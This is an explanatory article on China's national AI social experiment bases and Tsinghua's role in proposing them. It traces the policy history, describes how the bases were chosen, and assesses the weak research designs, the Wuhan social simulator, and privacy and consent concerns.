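# Tsinghua's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance and China's national intelligent society governance experiment bases

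## How a proposal for AI social experiments became policy, 2019 to early 2021

Scholars at Tsinghua University's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (THUISG, hereafter "the Institute") in Beijing study how artificial intelligence changes the way people live, work and deal with government, and how policy should respond. They use the term "intelligent society" for a society that uses AI widely. The Institute's head, Su Jun, is a professor of science and technology policy and an early advocate of a national programme of AI social experiments. In September 2021, under that programme, eight government bodies named 92 places and institutions as national experiment bases, each with an official mandate to study AI in real settings such as schools, clinics and city offices.

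### The logic of a social experiment

A social experiment is a study of how a policy or technology affects people and organisations outside the laboratory. In a 2020 article in the journal *China Soft Science*, Su, Wei Yuming and Huang Cui, a professor of public administration at Zhejiang University, described how they wanted AI social experiments to be designed. A Ministry of Education research base in Beijing, 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地(北京), reprinted the article in its newsletter *智慧教育资讯* (2022).

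The design starts with an intervention, a change that someone introduces in one group. Researchers then find a similar comparison group that does not get the change, and they measure both groups before and after. Without the comparison group, they could not separate the effect of the change from other events in the same months. They also need the earlier measurements to rule out differences that already existed between the groups.

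In a hypothetical case, District A installs an AI system that sorts residents' complaints and sends each one to the right office, while District B, a similar district of the same city, continues to do this by hand. The city records the average time to settle a complaint in each district for the year before and the year after the installation.

| Invented figures | Year before | Year after | Change |
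|---|---|---|---|
| District A (AI system) | 10 days | 7 days | −3 days |
| District B (no AI system) | 11 days | 9 days | −2 days |

Complaints now take three days less in District A, but they also take two days less in District B, which had no AI, perhaps because the city hired more staff everywhere. The system's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, (7 − 10) − (9 − 11) = −1, or one day saved. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that District A would have improved by the same two days as District B without the system, which nobody can check directly. If District A volunteered because it had an energetic new director, the assumption fails, and the estimate includes the director's effect as well as the software's. With one district on each side, the result could also be luck.

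The choice of measure matters too. If the share of complaints that residents had to file a second time had risen from 8 to 12 per cent in District A and stayed at 8 per cent in District B, the system would have saved a day but given worse answers.

If the city draws lots among forty districts, energetic directors should be split about equally between the two groups. The newsletter summarises a real trial of this kind, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and a colleague published in 2014. They matched 74 middle schools and 73 high schools in seven US states into similar pairs, then drew lots to decide which school in each pair would teach algebra with an AI tutoring program and which would teach it as before. There was no gain after the first year. In the second year, which a one-year pilot would have missed, the gain was about eight percentile points for a median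 pupil, statistically significant in the high schools but not in the middle schools.

Su, Wei and Huang use "social experiment" more loosely than that. They reserve "true experiment" for designs with random assignment and a controlled intervention, but they also count two weaker kinds of study as social experiments because these cost less, carry less ethical risk and are closer to ordinary life. In natural experiments, circumstances happen to sort people into groups, while quasi-experiments lack random sorting altogether. Readers can therefore infer little about a study's strength from the label alone.

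Their method for studying AI also has a weakness. Government and firms first introduce the technology, then researchers draw a random sample of the people and organisations it affects and choose others it does not affect for comparison. A random sample of District A's residents gives an accurate picture of District A, but does not account for the reasons District A got the system and District B did not. The authors recognise this and ask researchers to build a sampling frame while the technology is being introduced, so that everyone in it has as nearly equal a chance of exposure as possible. In practice, that means involving researchers before officials pick the site. The article also calls for ethics review, informed consent and standardised data that different regions can share.

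### Two meanings of one phrase

*Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance* (2025), by Lyu Peng of Central South University in Changsha, distinguishes two meanings of "intelligent society governance". The first is governing society with AI, as cities do with "city brains", platforms that pool a city's data to help run its services. Lyu calls this the current model. The second, which he calls the future model, is governing a society that AI has changed. In Lyu's reading, the central government launched the experiment bases to move from the current model to the future one.

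The Institute's scholars draw nearly the same distinction in *智能社会研究* ("Research on the Intelligent Society"), between AI as a tool of government and AI as something to be governed. In the invented districts, the first concerns how fast the offices settle complaints. The second concerns the effects on clerks whose work the system took over and on older residents who used to telephone, and whether people accept an answer that a machine helped produce. A project can do well on the first without ever examining the second, and the first is much easier to measure because the software logs how fast complaints are settled.

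### From a scholars' call to a ministry's task list

The account of how the programme began comes from people who took part. According to *智能社会研究*, one of the book's authors brought together nine other scholars in spring 2019 to call publicly for AI social experiments and for exploring a Chinese path for governing the intelligent society. Su published an article with the same title as the call in 2021, which suggests that he was the organiser. The book also presents the call as the first formal use of "intelligent society" as a concept. This claim is more about defining the concept than about using the words first, since a footnote in the same chapter notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, had already made "building an intelligent society" a task in its 2017 AI plan, and that Japan's government had written of a "super-smart society" in 2016.

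The government took up the idea within months. On 29 August 2019, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone*, which set the rules for a separate scheme under which cities try out AI technology and policy. The guidelines gave the zones four key tasks: demonstrating the technology, testing policies, running social experiments and building infrastructure. The social experiments were to be long-term and interdisciplinary, and zones were to record AI's effects on individual and organisational behaviour, employment structures and incomes.

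The ministry based its guidance on Xi Jinping's instructions and the 2017 plan, and did not mention the scholars. Su and Huang, writing that December, placed the proposal by scholars at Tsinghua, Zhejiang University and elsewhere before the ministry's guidance. The guidance is worded much like the proposal, in which the scholars had asked for "long-cycle, wide-field, multidisciplinary" experiments. The proposal seems likely to have influenced the ministry, but apart from the participants' own account, the only evidence is the timing and the similar wording.

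The guidance called for objective records and scientific assessment, but it did not require a comparison group or baseline measurement. Each zone had to send the ministry a yearly work summary, and the ministry wanted "new progress, new results, and new breakthroughs" publicised, which gave cities little reason to report that a system had no effect. The entry conditions also favoured places already strong in AI. In principle, a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about US$700 million) and related industries worth more than 20 billion yuan. Anyone who later compared such a city with an ordinary one would have had trouble separating the effect of AI from the effect of having many universities and technology firms.

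By the end of October 2019 there were AI pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei, 环球网 reported in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019). *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts seven zones by the end of 2019 and four more in March 2020. The total had reached 17 by December 2021, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021), against a target of about 20 by 2023.

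The ministry kept social experiments when it replaced the rules in September 2020. The revised *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020) added finding new ways to build an intelligent society to the zones' purpose and put more emphasis on commercialising AI. Local plans included both aims. The plan for Suzhou's zone, 苏州市人民政府办公室's *苏州市建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区实施方案* (2021), calls for the city to become an AI industry cluster, a showcase for AI in manufacturing, a pioneer in policy and a model area for social experiments with "humanistic care" by 2023. It focuses mainly on merging AI with the real economy.

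### The October conference and the case for starting early

On 12 October 2019 more than a hundred academics, officials and business people met at Tsinghua for the first national conference on AI social experiments. Tsinghua's Think Tank Centre, which Su directed, organised it. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, described the experiments as long-term social observation. He wanted staff, money and interim tasks planned for the long run, and stressed the steady accumulation of basic data. Lei Chaozi, head of the Ministry of Education's science and technology department, promised work on AI in education.

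The scientists spoke more about method and responsibility. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, said that problems arising from AI called for scientific research and methods, and hoped that China would lead the new field. Zhang Bo, head of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told AI researchers that they had to attend to the social effects of their work as well as to theory and technology. Participants also agreed that findings should reach the people who design the technology, according to the conference report reprinted by 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地(北京). Still, Li's "observation" is weaker than the design with control groups that Su and his co-authors published a year later, because an observer can record how long complaints take in one district without comparing it with another.

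Su and Huang made the public case for AI social experiments on 26 December 2019 in *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper. They described two main fears people have about AI. The first was losing control of the technology, for which they cited warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The second was upheaval in the social order, for which they cited the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thinks the real threat is AI's effect on work and the distribution of wealth. They also named a wider digital divide and cultural stagnation as concerns.

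They wanted to act at once because AI had only begun to spread and had not yet produced "lock-in", where so much depends on a technology that it becomes very hard to change course. Small experiments could find the harms without exposing the whole of society to them, and the findings could then shape technical standards and policy. This argument addresses a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described: by the time people know a new technology's effects, it is too entrenched to change easily. Early experiments are an attempt to learn some of those effects while people can still change the technology. The 2020 article contrasts this approach with past social experiments, which usually began after the damage had become plain. Its example is the Hawthorne studies of factory workers, which American industrialists commissioned in the 1920s because they were worried about falling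 output.

The argument is good for harms that show up inside a school or an office, but much weaker for some of the harms Su and Huang feared most. Mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth develop across whole economies. If firms in District A automate and win customers from firms in District B, the AI harms the comparison district too, and the difference between the districts no longer measures the harm. Early results can also go out of date. *智能社会研究* describes generative AI, which came into wide use only after these first experiments, as having transformed society.

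The 2020 article also draws a warning from the Hawthorne studies, in which workers knew that researchers were watching them and changed their behaviour. Staff in an official model district have at least as much reason to change theirs.

### The Institute and the first official cases

Sources disagree on when Tsinghua founded the Institute. *智能社会研究* gives 2019, and names Yao and Gu Binglin, a former president of Tsinghua, as co-chairs of its academic advisory committee. *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)*, an entry in ICANNWiki, an online reference work on internet governance, gives 2021. The university's launch notice, *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance*, is undated and describes the Institute only as "recently established". Its copyright line ends in 2021, but this is weak evidence because websites often update such lines automatically.

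Records from 2019 suggest the later date, because the Think Tank Centre ran the October conference and Su signed the *Guangming Daily* article as that centre's director. The work may have begun in 2019 and the formal launch come later, but no dated founding notice confirms this. At the launch, Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of the university's Party committee, said that the Institute would promote experimental work and help China take a global lead in the field.

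By June 2021 Su, the institute's head, led the national expert group on social experiments under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and Huang was the group's deputy head. That month Su and Huang, who had proposed the method, taught at courses for the six research institutions and ten regions that the Ministry of Education had chosen to run AI experiments in education.

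A month earlier the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Education and three other bodies had published a list of typical cases from the regions that ran AI social experiments in 2020. 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地(北京) reproduces the nine from education. They include English teaching and examinations with AI in the Wuhou district of Chengdu, robots for teaching about AI in Guangzhou, a "smart calligraphy" project in the same city and an AI laboratory for schools in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing. All nine titles end in "application case" and name a place or institution and a use of technology, but no outcome or comparison. The entry for Yuncheng, in Shanxi province, is an AI system that helps pupils choose their courses. Judging it as an experiment would require knowing how pupils there chose before the system arrived and how pupils in a similar city chose without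 it.

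## The 2021 call and the choice of 92 bases

In May 2021, the CAC and seven other government bodies invited applications for the new status of national experiment base. On 29 September they published the list of 92 selected bases. Ten were comprehensive bases, which cover several fields in one place, and 82 were specialised bases, which each work in one field. Nineteen of the specialised bases were for education, but they did not include Yuncheng, whose course-selection system had appeared among the typical cases that May.

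The CAC led the programme and comes first in published accounts of the signatories, sometimes as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its partners included the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Education. HUST, a university in Wuhan that won a base, also lists the National Health Commission, and Shandong University, another winner, also lists the General Administration of Sport. These are five of the eight signatories, and neither university names the other three. The ministries for civil affairs and the environment may be among them because they would fit the programme's subjects, but this is a guess.

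The Ministry of Science and Technology's AI pilot zones were a separate programme, in which social experiments were only one of several tasks. The CAC and its partners created their bases specifically for such experiments. The bases included universities, city districts and at least one rural county.

### Goals and tasks

According to the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base's *Smart Education Newsletter* (2022), the eight bodies set goals for the programme to meet by 2025. It was to produce application scenarios (concrete uses of AI in real settings), lessons and theory, standards and policies, and institutions suited to an intelligent society, as well as "demonstrations and models" for the rest of the country.

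None of these goals includes a numerical target, and all of them concern things to produce. A city could meet them all by opening an AI-assisted clinic, publishing a report on it and drafting a standard, without anyone learning whether patients were better off. Because the bases were also meant to produce models for others to follow, they had little reason to look for failures, as was true of the AI pilot zones before them.

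Each base had four tasks, which are easiest to follow with the invented complaints system from District A:

- Build application scenarios with leading AI technology, "one step ahead" of general use. District A installs the software that sorts complaints.
- Draw out lessons and theory, including ethical, safety and legal problems. Researchers find out whether answers got faster or worse, and for whom.
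- Write policies and standards to deal with the problems found. The district might require a clerk to check any complaint that the software rejects.
- Set up governance mechanisms. The district reorganises its offices and procedures around the new way of working.

This sequence closely resembles the one in the 2020 article by Su, Wei and Huang, who divided an AI social experiment into organised application, scientific measurement and feedback to developers and government. For measurement, they said researchers should use a comparison group and turn vague ideas about social impact into indicators such as income, travel habits, public satisfaction and acceptance of the technology. The eight bodies asked only for "social experiments and other research methods", so a base could carry out the second task with interviews and a case study. These methods may help find problems but cannot show how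 much of a change came from AI.

### The three partners

Applicants had to bring together a technology provider able to build an advanced application, a site where it would be used, and a research body with experience in data analysis, theory, and writing policies and standards. In District A, these might be a software company, the district's complaints office and a university.

Having a university join at the application stage is probably the strongest part of the design, because the university can measure how long complaints take before anyone switches the software on. But the partners applied with their site already settled, so the government could not choose between districts at random. A large base could still choose at random among its own schools or clinics. The published conditions require a feasible experimental plan and a system of assessment, but not a comparison group, measurements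 taken beforehand, ethics review or publication of the results.

They also do not require the research body to be independent of the other two. At Shandong University, the School of Physical Education started the sport base and runs it with the School of Software and a joint AI research centre. The three planned to build an information platform for monitoring residents' health through sport, as well as evaluation systems. If those systems cover the platform, staff at the university will be evaluating their colleagues' work.

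Dalian University of Technology and the Civil Affairs Bureau of Dalian, a port city in the north-east, jointly lead a base for community governance, according to the university's *Key Laboratories* page. The team includes twelve engineers from companies and six specialists in assessing risks to social stability. The bureau's involvement should make it easier to get into neighbourhoods and obtain records, but it also means that a local government office helps lead research on local government.

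A Beijing Normal University project to equip schools in border areas with smart technology divides roles in the same way, though it is outside the education bases. Provincial education departments make the policy and provide the sites where the equipment is used, and the university does the research. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, supplies the technology and has an obvious commercial interest in a good result. This arrangement doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes publishing the data and methods more important.

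The remaining conditions favoured places that were already well equipped. Applicants needed high-quality network infrastructure, AI research institutions, leading AI companies and a team to carry out the work, as well as local funding, staff and supportive policies. These requirements made projects more likely to get started, but they also mean that a system that works in a base may fail in a county with slow networks and no AI company nearby to repair it.

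### The advisers and the June courses

Su and Huang taught in the Ministry of Education's June courses at Beijing Normal University while the bases were being selected.

On 23 June Su taught more than 30 researchers and other staff from the six research institutions in the ministry's own programme. A CAC official gave an opening speech, and the day covered theory, methods, practical exercises and cases from other industries. The Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base reports that by the end the institutions broadly agreed on a framework, a procedure and the intended outputs. Two days later Huang taught more than 100 education officials, head teachers and teachers from the ten regions. Experts from the six institutions then coached each region separately on its experimental design, and the regions presented their results to the group.

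The courses taught experimental design in only a day, but they reached several future bases. Five of the ten regions (Ningxia, Wuhan, Guangzhou, Xiong'an and Beijing's Dongcheng district) won education bases that September, as did three of the six institutions (Zhejiang University, Peking University and Central China Normal University).

Participants may have learned different definitions of an experiment from different lecturers. Tong Lili of Beijing Normal University, who taught on both days, published her own framework for social experiments in education in 2022, dividing them into four types: intermediate, exploratory, comparative and collaborative. Her worked example is an "exploratory" experiment on whether educational apps reduce pupils' workload and make learning more efficient. Over three months, users at a primary school in Guangzhou and a secondary school in Xiong'an tried apps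 while specialists ran software tests. The team tested 100 apps for their logic, performance under load and ease of use.

The tests found problems, including weak protection of personal data at some companies, but they measured the apps rather than their effects on pupils. To find out whether pupils had less work or learned more, the team would have had to record homework time and test scores, preferably in similar classes with and without the apps. Without such comparisons, Tong's example does not meet even Su, Wei and Huang's loose definition of a social experiment.

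Su and Huang did this work as government advisers. The newsletter identifies Su by his university and as head of the CAC's expert group, without mentioning the Institute. Huang, the group's deputy head, did not work at Tsinghua. The list of education bases gives the applicant as Tsinghua University as a whole. The Institute was close to the programme through Su, but nothing in these records indicates that it drafted the call or chose the winners as an organisation.

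The expert group's role in the selection is also unclear. Both Tsinghua and Zhejiang University won education bases, and in April 2022 Huang presented Zhejiang's base at a research seminar. If the group advised on applications, its head and deputy head had an interest in two of them. A published recusal rule would resolve that concern.

### Who won

Of the 19 education bases, ten are universities: Zhejiang, Central China Normal, Tsinghua, Southeast, Peking, Anhui, Sichuan, Fudan, East China Normal and Nanjing Agricultural. One is a vocational college, the Yellow River Conservancy Technical Institute. The other eight are localities, ranging in size from the region of Ningxia to Yuhua, a district of Changsha. A local university, the provincial internet regulator and a district government bid jointly for the Chengdu base.

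Universities seem to lead far fewer of the bases in other fields. HUST says its base, which studies major chronic diseases, is the only one of 15 health bases led by a university, and Shandong University makes the same claim for its base in sport. Who leads a base affects what it can do. Peking University can design a careful study, but it needs a school authority's agreement to give a system to some schools while others wait. The Wuhan education bureau can arrange that itself, but it would then be judging its own policy.

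Ten of the bases are for city management, according to China Daily's *Pingding founds national smart social governance experimental base* (2022). One is in Pingding, a county in Shanxi province, which opened its base on 30 June 2022, nine months after the list came out. The county planned to share more data between departments and to use digital technology in public services, public safety and rural development. Many Chinese counties would have had similar plans without a base, and the announcement includes no question that an experiment could answer.

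Education, health and city management account for 44 of the 82 specialised bases. The other 38 are in elderly care, community governance, environmental governance and sport, but the universities and China Daily do not say how many are in each field. They also do not name the ten comprehensive bases, each of which in principle covers one city, district or county.

At least one successful applicant had been at work before the selection. Dalian University of Technology says its base was established in August 2021, a month before the public list. It credits the base with five research projects, 38 publications and 12 draft policy documents "as of May 2021", the month of the call. Unless the year is a misprint, these are earlier achievements of the team that applied, not results of the programme.

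None of the winners' accounts gives the number of applicants or the reasons for the choice. Fuller selection records would help researchers check whether the competition was fair and learn something about the effect of becoming a base. For example, if the eight bodies had scored every application and accepted those with 80 points or more, researchers could compare later results in a city that scored 79 with those in a city that scored 81. The two cities would be much alike, since both wanted a base, had partners ready and met the conditions. Without scores, or at least a list of the unsuccessful applicants, researchers have to compare the winners with places that may never have wanted to take part.

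### The questions set in December 2021

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body whose office is the CAC, gave the experiments a research agenda three months after the selection. The agenda appears in a box on "AI social governance experiments" in the national informatisation plan for 2021 to 2025 and covers five of the programme's seven fields.

| Field | Specialised bases | Questions in the December 2021 plan |
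|---|---|---|
| Education | 19 | How does AI affect teaching and the people taught, and what does its use in education do to society? |
| Health | 15 | How well does AI work in diagnosis, medical robots, public health, drug development and equipment management? How does it affect staff and patients, and privacy and ethics in disease control? |
| City management | 10 | How does AI affect administrative efficiency, city operations, road traffic and residents' satisfaction? |
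| Elderly care | Part of the other 38 | Is AI use correlated with older people's happiness and the standard of care? How will it change care models and care work? |
| Environmental governance | Part of the other 38 | How should environmental systems and supervision work with AI, and what happens to privacy and data security? |
| Community governance | Part of the other 38 | None |
| Sport | Part of the other 38 | None |

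The questions on city management are the easiest to test. A city can time its permit decisions and bus journeys, survey its residents, and make the same comparison as in Districts A and B. The question on elderly care is weaker because the plan calls for a correlation. Care homes that can afford AI monitoring may also have more nurses and better food, so their residents could be happier even if the monitoring has no effect.

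The commission's environmental questions covered working methods, privacy and data security, but not whether AI leads to cleaner air or water, so a base could answer them all without measuring pollution.

The box also has an item on preventing risks, which is not a separate field in the programme. The proposal is to combine AI with satellite images, video surveillance, networked sensors and emergency broadcasting to spot accidents and natural disasters early. This reads more like a product plan than a research question, although a city could test it by counting missed events and false alarms. The whole box follows a passage on public safety and monitoring risks in cities. In Lyu's terms, much of the box is about governing with AI, while the questions on privacy, ethics and care work are about governing a society that AI has changed.

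The last item is a national research platform that would pool data on society and run very large simulations of it. Its builders could use it to test policies that would be too costly or risky to try on real people. They would first need comparable data from places such as Wuhan and Ningxia on how people had responded to AI. The 2020 article called for standardised data of this kind, but the published conditions for becoming a base do not include a common set of measures.

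## What the bases have done and reported since 2022

In June 2025 Su Jun told the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum that the programme had 92 bases, more than 2,000 application scenarios and about 30,000 participants, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). Su did not explain who counts as a participant. The totals average about 22 scenarios per base but only 15 participants per scenario, so the participants may be mainly the researchers, officials and engineers who ran the projects. They cannot include everyone whose data the bases use, because one project in Wuhan draws on data about 1.18 million people.

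Su also did not say how many scenarios had a comparison group or earlier measurements, or how many had finished. The totals measure only the amount of activity, so any evidence about effects has to come from the individual bases.

### The education bases in April 2022

Seven of the 19 education bases presented their work at a seminar on 29 April 2022, seven months after the selection. The Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base organised the seminar and published short summaries.

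| Base | Work and plans presented |
|---|---|
| Peking University | Studies of inclusive education, early signs of unfairness, and how to divide work between people and machines; planned rules on which AI products schools may admit |
| Zhejiang University | An organisational structure, an expert committee and academic events |
| East China Normal University | Experiments on personalised learning, the future role of teachers and classroom teaching |
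| Central China Normal University | A teaching-assistant tool, Weizhujiao, in university courses; project-based AI lessons in Wuhan schools |
| Ningxia | Studies of how AI in lessons affects teaching methods, teaching performance, schools and families |
| Guangzhou | Four centres, for student development, teacher development, teaching research and "integration and innovation" |
| Yuhua district, Changsha | A local model of classroom teaching; planned systems for homework, campus safety warnings and online schooling |

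The summaries contain no results and describe no comparison groups. The lack of results is understandable, since seven months is less than a school year, but a missing comparison group is harder to fix later.

Ningxia's question was open, and a regional government could test it by introducing a system in some schools a year before the others. Central China Normal University planned to study the "positive influence" that Weizhujiao can have on teaching and learning. The phrase may just be loose wording in the summary, but a team that assumes a positive influence from the start is less likely to look for harm.

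Peking University's base ran a workshop in March 2022 in which more than 200 teachers learned to write about their own experience of AI at work. Over four online sessions, they discussed privacy, fairness and relations between people and machines, and submitted nearly 100 pieces of writing, which the base wanted to use as data for a collection of cases. These accounts can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, but they can't show how common those problems are, because the teachers chose to enrol and fewer than half submitted anything.

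East China Normal University came closest to reporting an outcome. Li Mengfei, a teacher at Yan'an Middle School in Shanghai, asked pupils to read classical Chinese aloud for homework, and speech-recognition software scored the recordings. He found that pupils did the work willingly, read better and knew the texts better. The software also saved teachers work, and shy pupils no longer had to recite in front of a teacher.

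The published account gives no scores and mentions no comparison class. The software being tested was also used to measure the results, so any rise in scores could mean that pupils had become better readers or that they had learned to speak in the way the software recognises most easily. It would have helped to have a second class recite to its teacher as usual, and to have an examiner mark recordings from both classes without knowing which class each came from.

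Other examples from the same group of teachers had less to do with AI. In one, pupils dissected a carp at home during an online biology lesson. The university also cites 2019 and 2021 journal articles by its researchers, but these cover ways of collecting data. One describes linking electronic whiteboards, wearable devices, cameras and sound recorders to track what pupils do in class.

### Two studies from Beijing Normal University

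Beijing Normal University took part in the Ministry of Education's own programme of experiments but did not win one of the education bases. Two of its studies are useful for comparison because their published accounts are more detailed.

In the three-month product test described earlier, Tong Lili's team checked each of 100 educational apps on 18 points without looking at its code. Some apps crashed or came with bundled plug-ins. Advertising links had become less common since earlier in the year, and the testers found no extra charges. Schools need this information when choosing an app, but it doesn't show what happens when pupils use the app for homework.

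The test was part of a longer effort from 2016 to 2022, in which the team tested about 150 popular apps a year and passed the results to officials and companies. The team credits this work with cutting the rate of advertising links by more than 30 per cent on average, but a national clean-up of educational apps, which eight government departments began in August 2019, could also explain the drop. If advertising fell just as fast in apps that the team had never tested, the testing probably made little difference.

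The other study covered 1,800 class hours in ten primary and ten secondary schools between 2019 and 2021. Some teachers had "monitoring and intervention" support in using educational technology. According to the team, these teachers understood how far to rely on the tools, and their pupils' interest did not turn into "technology worship". Teachers and parents were also careful with children's personal information. The account has no figures for teachers with or without this support.

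The team describes the comparison as randomly sampled. As in District A, that leaves open who got the support in the first place: perhaps the most thoughtful teachers volunteered. To support a causal claim, the team would need to publish:

- how it decided which teachers got support, and how the two groups compared in 2019;
- how it scored "technology worship", and whether the people scoring knew which teachers had support;
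- the results for both groups, with margins of error and the number of teachers who dropped out;
- how the school closures of 2020 affected each group.

The 1,800 hours also provide weaker evidence than 1,800 unrelated lessons would, because lessons in the same school tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of lessons per school and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between schools. If each of the 20 schools supplied 90 lessons and ρ were 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the divisor would be 1 + 89 × 0.2 = 18.8, and the 1,800 lessons would carry about as much information as 96 unrelated ones. This could still be enough to detect a large effect, but the team would have to report the calculation.

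### A campus, a county, a port and a mine

Tsinghua University Primary School has a low-carbon campus with a data platform, solar power and "smart" sports fields. Teachers also use AI to plan lessons and connect them with environmental work. According to Digital Watch, Dou Guimei, the school's principal and a co-director of Tsinghua's base, told the 2025 forum that the school had sent a low-carbon proposal to more than 10,000 students around the world. That figure measures publicity, and the session report gives none for energy use or for what pupils learned. Even if the school's electricity bill fell, the solar panels could account for the whole drop, so researchers would have to separate their effect from that of the AI.

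When Pingding county opened its city-management base in 2022, it aimed to improve its digital infrastructure, network security and online government and expand its digital economy by 2025. China Daily described it as the only county-level base in the country, which would make its results particularly useful to other counties. However, the announcement came on opening day and included no baseline figures, such as how long it took to get a permit in 2022.

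The community-governance base in Dalian works on public security, emergency management and assessing risks to social stability. It has 88 academic staff and has held hundreds of seminars, according to Dalian University of Technology's *State Experimental Base for Intelligent Society Governance*. The team's 38 earlier publications include pieces in news media as well as academic journals. The university doesn't name any AI system that residents used or report any outcomes for them.

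Su's team did some of its first case studies in Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Village Booth #69 Institute for Intelligent Society Governance, Tsinghua University* (2024) lists "intelligent agriculture and animal husbandry" in Ordos among the exhibits, along with an intelligent mining system and Duoduoping, a digital platform for citizen services. The listing gives no location for the mining system and no results for any of the three.

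Farming would be fairly easy to test, since a city has many herds and could compare animal deaths and costs on farms with and without the system. Mining safety is much harder to test because serious accidents are rare. A mine that averages two a year will have none in about one year out of seven by chance alone (e⁻² ≈ 0.14), so one accident-free year after an AI system is installed is very weak evidence that the system improved safety. Researchers would need data from many mines or many years, and would also have to count the jobs the system replaced.

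### The simulated city in Wuhan

Wuhan has the most ambitious project. Lyu treats the city as the leading example of the comprehensive bases and describes how it built a "large-scale social simulator" on its existing digital systems. Lyu belongs to the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which led the work and which Peking University helped set up in 2022. Version 1.0 of the simulator came out in October 2024. It followed a national forum on AI and social governance held in the same district eighteen months earlier, as reported in China Services Info's *OVC works with Peking University on intelligent social governance* (2023).

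The simulator is a virtual copy of Optics Valley, a high-tech district of about 518 square kilometres. It uses data on the district's 1.18 million people, with identities removed, according to the developers. Software agents represent individual residents, organisations such as companies and schools, and government bodies. Each agent has a way of thinking, abilities to perceive and act, and values that motivate it. The agents interact through transport, trade and public services, and the designers expect these interactions to produce larger patterns, such as new households and firms. This description comes from the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), which reprints a feature article, not a research paper, from the journal *Science*.

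Lyu argues that experiments in the simulator are cheap and can be repeated and undone. The simulator can run the same month twice, once with a new policy and once without it, which is impossible in a real city. Researchers therefore don't need to find a similar district for comparison, because they can compare the two runs of the same virtual district.

But a simulation's answer depends on its designers' assumptions about how people behave. Suppose an office that gets 1,000 calls a week wants to know how much staff time a chatbot would save. The designers assume that 60 per cent of callers will use it, saving a clerk five minutes each time. The simulated saving is 1,000 × 0.6 × 5 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a week. If only 20 per cent of real callers would use the chatbot, the true saving is less than 17 hours. Repeating the simulation would not help, because every run contains the same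 mistake. In a large simulator, the assumption might be built into the agents' values and habits, where it is harder to spot.

Simulation is still useful for working out the consequences of things people already know. It might show that closing a bridge would send traffic past a hospital, or that a plan fails even under generous assumptions. Officials could also use it to choose which of ten ideas to try in a real district. But simulation cannot establish how residents will react to a technology they have never encountered, which is mainly what the experiment bases were meant to find out.

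The developers could test the simulator by loading it with data up to a certain date, publishing a forecast of how many passengers a new bus route will carry, and comparing the forecast with the actual number a year later. They should also check whether the forecast is more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this year. The *Science* feature includes no such test. The main endorsement it presents as outside comes from the president of the Asian Social Simulation Association, who is Lyu himself under a different spelling of his name.

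China's main state research funder, the National Natural Science Foundation, seems to see the gap too. In January 2025 it called for a system to assess the credibility of simulated data, according to the CSET report *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025).

### Consent and surveillance

Hannas and colleagues are more worried about what officials could do with the simulator than about its accuracy. They quote Zhu Songchun, the institute's chief scientist, who said in October 2024 that the simulator would support "social governance through early warning and analysis" and help to monitor population flow. The platform combines data from individuals, groups and public services. They argue that AI in Wuhan has gone from supporting industry to "a design for total management". Their evidence is mostly what the developers say they intend, so it does not show that officials have used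 the simulator against anyone. They also write with American competition with China in mind, although the uses they quote come from the developers themselves.

The institute responds to the privacy problem by saying that the data are de-identified. Removing names gives some protection, but few people share the same home, workplace and daily timetable, so detailed records can often be traced back to a person. The PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence does not say which records it used or whether residents could refuse. At the 2025 forum, Su called privacy one of the challenges of an intelligent society and said that people must not become slaves of technology, but he did not discuss the simulator.

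Asking people for consent tells them that researchers are watching, which can change how they behave, as in the Hawthorne studies. Su, Wei and Huang still wanted researchers to ask for it in AI experiments, with extra protection for vulnerable groups, partly because the effects on people might be long-lasting and hard to control. Tong went further and called for an independent third party to organise each experiment.

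China's national AI ethics norms, issued in the same month as the list of bases, give people the right to refuse an AI service and to stop using it at any time. The accounts of the bases do not explain how a pupil or resident would do this. It is easy to ask a teacher for consent before a writing workshop, but a resident can hardly opt out of a system that handles every complaint in the city unless the city keeps a human alternative.

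Some criticism comes from researchers close to the programme, including Gu Xiaoqing, who leads a research team at East China Normal University. In a 2022 article, Hao Xiangjun and Gu argue that companies have pushed unproven technology into schools for profit. The article, which the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base reprinted, is blunter than most of the bases' reports. Hao and Gu say that products sold as personalised learning mostly provide exercises and videos, and that some technology intrudes on pupils' freedom and safety in the name of caring for them.

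Their remedy is to start with small pilots, look for "unexpected events", work out what caused them, and then change the technology or the way schools use it. By that standard, a report with no unexpected events is poor, because the pilots are meant to find them.

### Assessment and the missing failures

Each applicant needed its own assessment system, but the published conditions do not name an outside assessor or a pass mark. A search found no published assessments of the bases. It is therefore unclear who judges them or whether any has failed. Su's figure of 92 bases in June 2025 matches the number chosen in 2021, which suggests that none had lost its status, unless he was quoting the original list.

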